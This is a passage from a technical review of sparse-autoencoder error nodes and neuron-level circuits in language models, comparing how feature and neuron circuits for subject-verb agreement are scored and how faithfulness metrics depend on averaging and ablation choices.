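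Delisle and Tan also measured how much the dominant direction inflates the scores of SAEs that others have released. For the original Gemma Scope, the share of variance left unexplained outside that direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the share left unexplained overall, apparently because of how its activations are normalised. For released Pythia SAEs, the typical ratio was 1.49, whereas the rough estimate given earlier for Marks and colleagues' SAEs rested on a ratio of more than 4.5. At 1.49, an SAE that leaves 4% of the total variance unexplained would miss about 6% of the variance outside the dominant direction, rather than 18% or more. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be hiding a large error in the Gemma circuits, and may hide less in the Pythia circuits than the earlier estimate suggested.

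### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a test of whether a reconstruction preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and call the result a proxy. From the proxy they derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

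model's loss ≤ proxy's loss + reconstruction gap + Δη + sampling margin.

The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference between the losses of the model and the proxy. To compute the proxy's loss, the researchers allow it to use only features that were active on a separate set of texts. The term η is the share of new inputs that need a feature outside this pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The sampling margin shrinks as the number of test sequences N grows. For a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, the margin is

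2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N).

Suppose the proxy's loss is 5 bits per token, the gap is 0.5, Δ is 19 and η is 2%. With 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.84 and the limit is 6.7 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if the limit is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that loss is 15.6 bits, so the certificate in this example is clearly non-vacuous.

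They obtained non-vacuous certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify, partly because the SAEs reconstruct them better and the remaining layers amplify the error less. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made little difference. We would expect amplification if the distortion view is right, since a small error in an early layer passes through more layers that can enlarge it.

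But this test is too weak to show that a proxy preserves agreement. A proxy could do far better than random guessing and still have lost the distinction between "is" and "are", which affects only a small fraction of tokens. The certificate also covers one SAE at a time, whereas agreement circuits use one at every layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive loss and do not address whether individual features cause the model's behavior.

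The reconstruction gap might be more useful than the certificate. One could measure it on the agreement sentences, at the tokens where ablating the errors reduces m. If removing the errors also ruined predictions unrelated to number, distortion would be a likely explanation. The probabilities of the two verb forms would also help, because a model that has lost only the subject's number should still predict a verb, while a badly distorted one may not. m can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

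### What swapping the error shows

The best evidence against pure distortion in agreement comes from swapping errors between sentences. In the example with "girl" and "manager", the error was 1.5 for both "girl" and "girls", so swapping one for the other would change nothing, even though ablating the error would destroy agreement. If errors contained no information about number, their indirect effects should follow the same pattern.

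When Kutsyk and colleagues replaced the values of last-token error nodes in Gemma-2-2B with those from the counterfactual sentence, the model's preference shifted towards the other verb, so the errors must change with the subject's number.

A defender of the distortion view could answer that a swap also produces an abnormal vector, because it combines one sentence's features with another's error. That might weaken agreement without conveying anything about number. But harm of this kind should occur whichever way the error moves. Suppose d is the size and direction of the move, and compare

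m = 4 − d² (distortion) with m = 4 − d (information).

The distortion curve is flat at d = 0, so attribution patching would give the error a score of zero, even though the true effect for d = 0.5 would be −0.25. If the error carries information, the score and the true effect are both −0.5, and a move in the opposite direction would raise m. Distortion alone could hardly produce the close match between attribution scores and true effects that Kutsyk and colleagues found for these nodes.

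A control like Delisle and Tan's would settle the point more directly. One could take the error from a sentence with a different subject of the same number, such as "The boys that the assistants hate", and put it into "The girls that the assistants hate". This swap should lower m about as much as removing the error did if the damage comes from distortion, but should leave m unchanged if the error matters only for the number information it carries.

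Even so, the swaps don't show how much of the ablation damage comes from lost information. Kutsyk and colleagues ablated errors at up to 24 layers at once, which could distort the activations far more than a single swap does. The later layers evidently still worked to some extent, since restoring a few dozen features at layers 18 and 19 brought back most of the effect. So any serious distortion must have done its damage mainly before those features formed. A mixture of lost information and distortion seems more plausible to me than either alone, but the proportions are unknown.

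### Restoring the two parts separately

A reader of Kutsyk and colleagues' post proposed using Engels and colleagues' split to measure those proportions. One would ablate the errors as before, restore only the linearly predictable part at each layer, and measure faithfulness, then repeat this with only the remainder. If the remainder alone repaired agreement, the errors would matter mainly because they keep the activations normal. If the predictable part alone repaired it, the errors would probably contain real features that the SAEs haven't learned. The reader suggested that such features might be weak and spread over several dimensions, so an SAE would need several dictionary entries to represent them and would gain little accuracy from doing so.

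Kutsyk replied that distortion was plausible but didn't obviously explain the effect of the swaps. The reader agreed that this made the distortion explanation much weaker, although both causes could contribute. Nobody seems to have published the experiment since. The closest result is still from Gemma 2 9B, where both parts repaired the loss on ordinary text roughly in proportion to their size.

The outcome could be hard to interpret, because the remainder can also contain information about grammatical number. Suppose an SAE has a plural feature but underestimates it by 0.5 whenever it is active. The error is then 0.5 for plural subjects and zero for singular ones, so the error alone distinguishes them. A regression fitted on ordinary text might leave some of this information in the remainder, and restoring the remainder would then look like evidence for distortion.

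A simpler experiment, which avoids the regression, would replace each error with its average over sentences whose subject has the same number, rather than over all sentences. Both replacements remove what is specific to the individual sentence, so they should distort the activations to a similar degree, but only the same-number average keeps the information about number. If faithfulness recovered, the original ablation did its damage by removing that information. If it stayed low, distortion or the loss of some other content would be the better explanation.

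## The view that circuits of neurons make the error node unnecessary

Reconstruction error exists only because an SAE replaces the model's activations with an approximation. Arora and colleagues propose leaving the activations as they are and building the circuit from neurons. Neurons are the model's own variables, so there is no reconstruction error. If a neuron circuit can be as small and faithful as a feature circuit, neither an error node nor an SAE is necessary.

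One objection to this view is that neuron circuits are large. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of the agreement performance in Pythia-70M, and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Arora and colleagues attribute these sizes to choosing the wrong neurons and scoring them with integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep models.

They also criticize SAEs for reasons unrelated to the error. An SAE may split one concept among several features, or a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. Studying a model over the course of its training also requires training new SAEs along the way, whereas the neurons are already there.

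### Two kinds of neuron

An MLP works in two stages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues mainly studied, it first turns its input x into a hidden vector of 14,336 activations,

h = SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux.

G and U are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is near zero for very negative z and near z for large positive z. Another matrix D, the down projection, then turns h into the output Dh, which has 4,096 coordinates and goes into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues use the coordinates of h as their neurons, while the MLP neurons in Marks and colleagues' circuits are coordinates of Dh.

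The coordinates of h are a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out these directions, because the nonlinear step acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a simpler nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes changes what the MLP computes, so training may favor lining up useful properties with them.

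The output has no such axes. We could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves the same but has different coordinates. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the output to mean anything.

The choice between hidden neurons and output coordinates also affects the size of a circuit. Suppose one hidden neuron with an activation of 2 writes along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and m is 0.5 times the sum of the output's coordinates. The output is then (1, 1, 1, 1) and m is 2. A circuit of hidden neurons needs one node to reproduce m, but a circuit of output coordinates needs all four, since each contributes only 0.5. In Llama, a neuron can spread its effect over 4,096 coordinates.

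The attribution scores are consistent with this. Arora and colleagues found that the scores of hidden neurons varied more than those of the other kinds of neuron and had more extreme values, so fewer high-scoring nodes are needed to add up to a large effect. The top hidden neurons were also spread fairly evenly through the model, while the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

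### Relevance patching

The other change is in how the nodes are scored. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in a node's activation by a slope, just as attribution patching does. But the slope comes from a modified backward pass, in which the software treats some quantities as constants. In Arora and colleagues' version these are

- the divisor in each normalisation step
- the attention pattern
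- the factor 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in SiLU.

The forward pass stays the same, so the activations and output are the model's own. Arora and colleagues also evaluate the finished circuit on the unmodified model.

Holding the factor in SiLU constant helps where the curve is flat. SiLU has its lowest point near z = −1.28, where its value is −0.28 and its slope is zero. Ordinary attribution patching therefore predicts that changing z has no effect. RelP uses the constant factor, about 0.22, as the slope:

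| New value of z | True change in SiLU | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.50 |

The RelP estimate is exact when the new value is zero, because it follows a straight line from the current point to the origin. For other values, it can still be very inaccurate.

RelP halves the gradient at the product of Gx and Ux (the half rule). Without this rule, a path through three such MLPs would count eight times as much as it should.

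*RelP* developed the method at the same time and compared its scores with true effects on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For MLP outputs, the correlation rose from 0.51 with attribution patching to 0.97 with RelP in Pythia-70M, and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. For the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Each score is a sum over all the coordinates of a component, so the correlations don't show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

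Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a benchmark of circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. Averaged over five tasks and all circuit sizes, faithfulness was 0.08 away from the ideal value of 1, the same as for the better version of plain attribution patching. So the advantage of RelP seems to depend on what it is used to score.

### Agreement in Llama and Gemma

For the agreement test, Arora and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and all four templates. They searched for circuits on 300 sentence pairs per template and evaluated them on 40 others. Each circuit used one kind of node. The options were neurons from the MLP hidden activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs or residual stream, and SAE features from any one of the last three. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope collection and had eight features per activation coordinate. An SAE's error could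 also enter the circuit as a node if its score was high enough.

With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP removed this difference in size, and about 200 hidden neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden neurons at each token position, so on a six-token input this is roughly one hidden neuron in 14,000.

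This is a strong result because the feature circuits were helped by error nodes, each of which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama. RelP made only a slight difference to circuits of MLP features and didn't improve those of residual-stream features.

The ranking didn't depend on matched sentence pairs. When Arora and colleagues scored nodes on the original sentences alone, by comparing each activation with zero, hidden neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other kinds of node. This also held when they evaluated these circuits with zero ablation.

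The appendix reports the same paired experiment on Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and on Gemma-2-9B, with about 16,000. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues describe the neuron circuits as approaching the SAE circuits or competitive with them, a weaker claim than they make for Llama. The number of SAE features made little difference, but we can infer little about the error from this, since error nodes could enter the circuits at either size.

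### RelP on Pythia-70M

The agreement experiment in *RelP* helps separate the two changes because it combines the new scoring method with the kind of neuron Marks and colleagues used. The researchers searched for circuits on 300 examples and tested them on 100 others.

RelP did about as well as integrated gradients for feature circuits with error nodes, using one backward pass instead of ten integration steps. It did better than integrated gradients for neuron circuits and for feature circuits without the attention and MLP errors. But the neuron circuits still needed roughly 1,500 nodes to reach half of the performance, so most of the improvement that Arora and colleagues found probably comes from using hidden neurons. The factor of 100 they found with integrated gradients also suggests this.

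Feature circuits found with RelP also failed without their residual-stream errors, so the failure is less likely to have come from integrated gradients picking the wrong features.

The two versions of RelP differ. The experiment on Pythia let gradients flow through the attention pattern, and it didn't use the half rule because Pythia's MLPs don't multiply two vectors together. Neither paper tests hidden neurons in Pythia-70M, so nobody has shown that the 1,500 neurons there would shrink to a few dozen.

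### What stays intact

Arora and colleagues define a circuit so that ablation applies only to nodes of the type being tested. When those nodes are hidden neurons, the attention layers still process whatever input reaches them, and the residual stream still carries the token embeddings.

If every hidden neuron is set to its average while the model processes "The athletes that the managers like", the embedding of "athletes" still differs from that of "athlete". Attention can copy some of that difference to "like", and the output calculation may then favor "do". In the simple template, the subject is the last token, so attention isn't needed. The empty circuit, which is meant to contain no information about the subject, may therefore already do part of the task.

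Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 1 when all the hidden neurons have their average values, and 3.7 for the circuit. Faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.9. The circuit explains 90% of what the MLPs add, but it doesn't explain the baseline of 1. A completeness of 0 would mean that ablating the circuit lowers m only to 1. If the nodes were the whole residual stream, the baseline would be 0, given equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. The published scores have the baseline subtracted, so they don't show how much of the agreement remains without the MLPs.

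This doesn't spoil the comparison between hidden neurons and MLP features in Llama. Because the down projection is linear, averaging the hidden activations gives the average output. An SAE's features and its error also add up to the output, so averaging all of them gives the same vector again. The empty circuit is therefore the same for hidden neurons, output coordinates and MLP features, and the factor of 100 is a fair comparison. (Gemma's MLP SAEs come after a normalisation step, which isn't linear, so the baselines may differ there.)

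Comparisons with residual-stream circuits are less fair. A residual-stream circuit has to keep at least one node at every layer, or information about grammatical number won't reach the output. In Llama, that means at least 32 nodes, even if each layer had one perfect feature for number. A circuit of hidden neurons needs only the nodes that add new information, since the residual stream carries it to later layers.

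For the same reason, the 200 neurons in Llama aren't directly comparable to the 1,500 and 50,000 that Marks and colleagues reported. Their neuron circuits had to account for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream together.

In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the errors of the residual-stream SAEs mattered most. Arora and colleagues avoid these errors by not dividing up the residual stream, but a circuit made only of MLP features would avoid them too. To find out how much the neurons themselves contribute, one would have to remove the error nodes from the MLP feature circuits in Llama and compare the resulting circuits with the 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues report scores for those feature circuits only with error nodes allowed.

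A circuit that leaves attention intact also doesn't explain it. A list of hidden neurons can show that "plural" is present at the subject and later at the last token, but not how attention moved it there.

RelP has a related drawback: it freezes the attention pattern, so it assigns no credit to a neuron that matters only because it directs attention. If agreement depended on many such neurons, the circuits should have scored badly, because the evaluation uses the real model. They may score well because the subject is always in the same place within a template, so averages over the dataset could be enough to direct attention to it. That might not be true of ordinary text.

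Arora and colleagues examined connections between neurons. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring hidden neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and kept the edges with the largest weights. It took about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is far too many to draw, even though the circuit has few nodes. Edges between different positions run through attention, but the circuit doesn't show which heads carry them.

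### Whether people can read the neurons

The usual reason for preferring SAE features is that people can understand them. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe features and neurons from Pythia-70M and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. For each feature or neuron, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, some example texts, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. They rated the 30 features or neurons with the highest scores in each circuit.

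| Drawn from | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Professor-or-nurse classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The 32-point gap on agreement is large. Neurons chosen for their effect on agreement were no more readable than random neurons, while features chosen the same way were rated almost ten points higher than random ones.

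But these neurons were not MLP hidden activations. If Arora and colleagues are right about privileged bases, we should expect low ratings for these neurons, and we can learn little about hidden neurons from the ratings. The raters were also an unusual group, recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often described the topic of the texts and overlooked grammar, which may have lowered the ratings for agreement in particular.

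Arora and colleagues report no human ratings. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, they looked through a circuit of 500 hidden neurons with the help of automatic descriptions from an earlier project, and analysed five of the neurons by hand. Four of them illustrate how far the two kinds of description agree:

| Neuron | Where it acts | Analysis by hand | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
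| Layer 17, no. 4140 | Subject | Positive on plural nouns in several languages | Positive on words for qualities or categories, negative on the plural suffix |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Subject | Negative on plural subjects in English | Negative on direct references to objects or concepts |
| Layer 29, no. 10537 | Last noun | Active before forms of "be" in several languages | Negative on words indicating actions |
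| Layer 30, no. 11158 | Last noun | Positive on "it", negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns | Positive on "it" and "may" |

The manual analysis gives a sensible account. Neurons in the middle layers register the subject's number, and neurons in late layers at the last noun prepare for the verb, much like the features in Marks and colleagues' circuits. The existence of such neurons is evidence against the belief that neurons can't be interpreted.

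The automatic descriptions are much less convincing. The one for the layer 19 neuron misses the plural subjects, and the one for the layer 17 neuron attaches plurals to the opposite sign, possibly in part because the descriptions were written for the chat version of Llama, while the circuit comes from the base version. Many other neurons on the list have descriptions that aren't visibly related to agreement, such as one at the subject that supposedly responds to chemical production processes. A neuron can also mean one thing when positive and another when negative, so 500 nodes may need up to 1,000 descriptions.

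The evidence that hidden neurons can be both readable and important is better outside subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For most of their 50 questions about capitals, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. But because they chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, the other 234 may be much harder to explain.

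Arora and colleagues' study of addition shows that a neuron can be interpretable even when its automatic description is poor. The attribution score of one neuron in layer 21 is higher for a random sum ending in 1 than for a random sum ending in another digit 99.9% of the time. Yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. They found the neuron by grouping the problems by the last digit of the sum and looking for scores that tracked that digit. The same search would be easy for agreement, with singular and plural subjects as the two groups, and it wouldn't depend on the automatic descriptions.

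Proponents of this view concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better descriptions of neurons and ways to group them. Removing the error node therefore leaves the unreadable part of the circuit in place but divides it into single numbers that researchers can examine one at a time. They can't do this with an error vector, because its coordinates have no meaning of their own.

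## Whether the scores depend on how they are computed

Much of the evidence so far consists of faithfulness scores, and the formula leaves several choices open. One is when to take the average. Suppose we test a circuit on three prompts:

| Prompt | m, full model | m, circuit | m, empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

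On the third prompt, the model barely prefers the correct verb and the empty circuit does almost as well, so the denominator is only 0.1. The circuit scores 9 even though its m is within 0.8 of the model's, closer than on the other two prompts.

The mean of the three scores is 3.33. If we instead average each column of m and then divide, we get (1.83 − 0.03)/(3.07 − 0.03), or 0.59. This second method weights each prompt by how much higher m is for the full model than for the empty circuit. Here the weights are 5, 4 and 0.1, so the third prompt has about 1% of the total weight.

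Scores for single prompts can also have the wrong sign. If m is 0.2 for the model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 1.5/(−0.3), or −5, although the circuit favours the correct verb more strongly than the model does.

Marks and colleagues define m(C) as an average over inputs, so they divide only after averaging. Arora and colleagues do the same for both faithfulness and completeness. Kutsyk and colleagues instead compute a score for each sentence and then average the scores, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those in the other two papers.

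Averaging before dividing does not keep faithfulness scores between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies Marks and colleagues' formula to feature circuits for ambiguous sentence openings. In one type, a noun could be the object of the verb before it or the subject of a new clause, like "the soup" in "While the cook stirred the soup". The circuit for this type in Pythia-70M has a faithfulness of 3.48. A few near-ties can't easily explain such a high score. The circuit may lack nodes that oppose the correct continuation, or the model's average preference may be small. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for two types of ambiguity scored only 0.23 and 0.07. Lowering the threshold to admit more nodes moved faithfulness slowly but unsteadily towards 1, so a score at a single circuit size can mislead.

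### Near-ties in Gemma-2-2B

Kutsyk and colleagues found the averaging problem when they repeated Marks and colleagues' evaluation for agreement across a relative clause. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but many individual scores were far outside the range 0 to 1. Most of these came from sentences on which the full model's m was between −1 and 1. The empty circuit's m was also in that range, so the denominator could be close to zero.

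They then kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model's m was above 4, meaning it gave the correct verb at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one. On these sentences, the same circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.526, and circuits of other sizes also lost roughly 0.3.

The remaining scores formed two groups. The circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's performance on about half of the sentences and almost none on the others, so the average of 0.526 describes neither group. It would be worth checking whether the two groups differ in the subject's number or in the choice of verb.

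But besides removing outliers, the filter changes which sentences are tested. It discards two-thirds of the examples, including all those with m between 1 and 4, where extreme scores were less of a problem. Suppose a circuit gives m = 3 on every sentence and the empty circuit gives 0. The first circuit's faithfulness is 1 where the model's m is 3 and 0.5 where the model's m is 6. Keeping only sentences where the model's m is above 4 would lower the circuit's average even with no outliers to remove.

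We therefore can't attribute the whole drop from 0.833 to 0.526 to near-ties. Dividing last on all 50,538 examples would show how much of it comes from the averaging. The drop also doesn't mean that Marks and colleagues' scores are 0.3 too high, since they average differently and choose nodes with integrated gradients instead of attribution patching. Kutsyk and colleagues don't claim that it does. All their later experiments used the filtered sentences, so those results apply to sentences that are easy for the model.

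### What replaces an ablated node

A researcher also has to choose what value to give an ablated node. Suppose a node outside the circuit has an activation of 10 for plural subjects and 8 for singular ones, and the test sentence has a plural subject.

| Replacement | Value | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects | 9 | No information about number, but the usual sign that there is a subject |
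| Mean over plural subjects only | 10 | The correct number |
| Mean over the counterfactual inputs | 8 | The wrong number |
| Zero | 0 | An activation that neither kind of subject produces |

The dataset used to compute the mean matters as much as the choice between mean and zero ablation. A mean computed only over plural subjects would leave the answer in every ablated node. Marks and colleagues take the mean over their dataset at each token position, which avoids this problem if the dataset contains singular and plural subjects in similar numbers.

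If m responded linearly to every node, the balanced mean and the counterfactual mean would give the same faithfulness, because the balanced mean moves each node half as far and so halves both the numerator and the denominator. Zero ablation would generally give a different score, because it moves some nodes much further than others.

When the response is nonlinear, however, faithfulness can depend on which replacement values we use. Let a feature f and an error e both be 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and let m = 4fe − 2 on a plural sentence. The full model has m = 2. Suppose we remove the error from the circuit, leaving only f. If we replace removed components with their balanced mean of 0.5, m(C) is 0 and m(∅), where both f and e are replaced, is −1, so faithfulness is 1/3. If we use the counterfactual value of 0 instead, m(C) and m(∅) are both −2 and faithfulness is 0.

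Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in how researchers ablate a model can greatly change faithfulness scores. They argue that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation. Under zero ablation, an agreement circuit has to process this kind of sentence as well as choose the verb form. A circuit that fails at the first task could still explain well how the model chooses between "has" and "have".

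### Leaving out the early layers

Marks and colleagues don't evaluate the first third of their circuits, because early nodes often respond to particular words. Suppose they find a circuit using sentences about girls and test it on sentences about farmers. The circuit may contain an early feature for "girls" but none for "farmers". Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit would remove the subject before the later nodes could use it, so the score would be a poor measure of how those nodes handle number.

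The model's early layers are left intact. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* explains that those layers count as part of the circuit whether or not their nodes passed the threshold. For Pythia-70M, that paper leaves only the token embeddings and the first layer intact, which is less of the model than the other paper leaves. Their scores for Pythia would therefore not be on quite the same scale even if both papers had used the same sentences.

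Marks and colleagues also keep the early error nodes when they remove the other errors from a circuit. The early layers therefore still run on exact activations, which may already encode whether the subject is singular or plural before the tested layers begin. This matters most in the simple template, where the subject is also the last token. Removing the early errors too would probably lower the scores further.

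How much further is unclear. Ablating the last token's errors over four early layers did little harm in Gemma-2-2B, but that experiment didn't ablate the early errors at the subject noun, which could matter most. One could evaluate the whole circuit on test sentences that recombine words from the training sentences, but this would provide less evidence that the circuit works for other nouns.

### Self-repair

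Ablation can also change what the rest of the model does. In self-repair, other parts compensate for the missing one, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. The drop in performance after ablation is then smaller than the part's normal contribution.

Suppose that features normally add 2.8 to m and errors add 1.2. Without self-repair, removing the errors would lower m from 4 to 2.8, an error share of 30%. If later features compensate by adding another 0.8, m falls only to 3.6 and the measured share is 10%. Both shares are valid, but the first measures what the errors contribute in the intact model, while the second measures the net loss after the model replaces most of that contribution.

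Completeness scores have the opposite problem. If we ablate the circuit and an otherwise idle backup takes over, the complement gets a high score, which counts against the circuit. This penalty is correct under the standard that Wang and colleagues set for GPT-2, because the circuit should have included the backup. But the circuit may be adequate without the backup for someone who wants to know only how the model normally chooses the verb.

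As Kutsyk and colleagues warn, self-repair may hide some of the harm from ablating errors over only four layers. Ablating them over eight may leave less of the model able to compensate. One could look for self-repair directly by recording the activations of later features before and after removing an error. If features that promote the correct verb become more active, they are compensating for the removed error.

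### Consistency and specificity

A high average score doesn't show that the model uses the same nodes on every sentence, or that those nodes are specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties in five models with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. None of them tested subject-verb agreement.

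For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit (they also tried other sizes). The task's circuit S contains the nodes that appear in at least half of these. They then measured

- reuse, the average fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to S
- necessity, (accuracy after ablating a random set − accuracy after ablating S) / normal accuracy
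- the specificity gap, the loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

The random set has as many nodes of each type as S. Suppose a model's normal accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 70% without the random set and to 20% without S. Necessity is then (70 − 20)/80, or 0.63. If ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy by 35 points on average, the specificity gap is 60 − 35 = 25 points.

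Li and Subramani compared circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs with circuits of MLP hidden neurons. They scored the nodes with a form of integrated gradients and with RelP.

| Nodes | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Hidden neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
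| Hidden neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same components recur from example to example, but removing them damages other tasks about as much as the task being studied. Hidden neurons are much more specific to the task, but few of them recur.

The low reuse does not necessarily extend to the agreement circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% amounts to almost 24,000 hidden neurons per example, and many of these probably have very little effect. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for agreement in Llama make up about 0.04% of that model's hidden neurons, a far smaller share than the 1% in Li and Subramani's smallest circuits. Neurons in such a small, high-scoring set might recur much more often across examples. Arora and colleagues average each neuron's score over 300 pairs, so their results don't show whether the same neurons recur from pair to pair.

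The scoring method strongly affected which nodes entered the circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of nodes that two circuits share divided by the number of distinct nodes in the two combined. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Changing the task altered component circuits less than changing the method did. The component circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

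The choice between zero and mean ablation mattered less. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results, then repeated the experiments with means over the counterfactual inputs. Switching to means raised the specificity gap for neuron circuits from 29.4 to 36.1 points with integrated gradients and from 26.8 to 30.7 with RelP. The necessity of RelP's neuron circuits in the two Llama models fell from just under 0.5 to between 0.36 and 0.39. But neurons remained specific under both kinds of ablation, while components did not.

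### Feature circuits with the errors held fixed

In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeat the experiments on SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. They put a Gemma Scope SAE on the residual stream after each of the 26 layers and, like Marks and colleagues, chose SAEs with close to 100 active features per token. On the task prompts, these SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. The error nodes in Gemma's agreement circuits may be similarly large at some layers, though the agreement sentences differ from these prompts.

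With integrated gradients, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Li and Subramani tried larger dictionaries on three of the tasks, but these didn't increase reuse.

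The name-completion task shows how a circuit shared across examples can miss features that affect the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each example separately lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Agreement may be less prone to this problem because the answer is always either singular or plural, whatever the noun.

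Li and Subramani compute each error on the intact model and hold it fixed while they ablate features, so the model keeps receiving the original errors at every layer. In the agreement experiments that leave error nodes in place, by contrast, ablating earlier features can change an error. Li and Subramani's model still lost all of its accuracy on addition when they ablated that task's features, so the information in the original errors wasn't enough to produce the answer.

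The same procedure could show why ablating a few features destroys agreement even with the errors in place. If later errors depend on those features for the subject's number, holding the errors at their original values should restore much of the agreement. If agreement still failed, the errors would not be enough to produce it without the features. Nobody seems to have tried this on agreement.

### Which conclusions hold up

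Researchers have found that residual-stream errors matter more than attention and MLP errors in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, whether they score the nodes with integrated gradients or another method, and under both ways of averaging. This order also makes sense structurally, since nothing bypasses the residual stream. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with zero ablation, though it would be surprising if the order reversed.

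Arora and colleagues' finding that hidden neurons give much smaller circuits than MLP output coordinates is also fairly secure. It held in Llama with both scoring methods and both kinds of ablation, and also in two Gemma models. The hundredfold difference in circuit size is far larger than any change that averaging or ablation seems likely to cause.

There is less evidence that ablating a few features eliminates agreement. The result comes from two models but essentially one procedure, and the size of the effect could change if the early layers were included or the errors were held fixed. Li and Subramani's appendix offers some support from other tasks.

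Exact percentages are much less reliable. A faithfulness of 0.8 in one paper and 0.5 in another may describe equally good circuits, because changing the test sentences and removing outliers changed a single circuit's score by that much. An error share measured by removing nodes also depends on the value that replaces them and on self-repair. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the same choices apply to both circuits, but a choice can still favour one kind of node.

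Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Arora and colleagues evaluate each template on 40 pairs. If scores split evenly between 0 and 1, roughly as they did in Gemma, the standard error of a mean over 40 pairs is 0.5/√40, or about 0.08. A true mean of 0.5 could easily be measured as anything from 0.35 to 0.65. Scores for near-perfect circuits, such as the 200-neuron one, should vary less because nearly every pair has to score close to 1.

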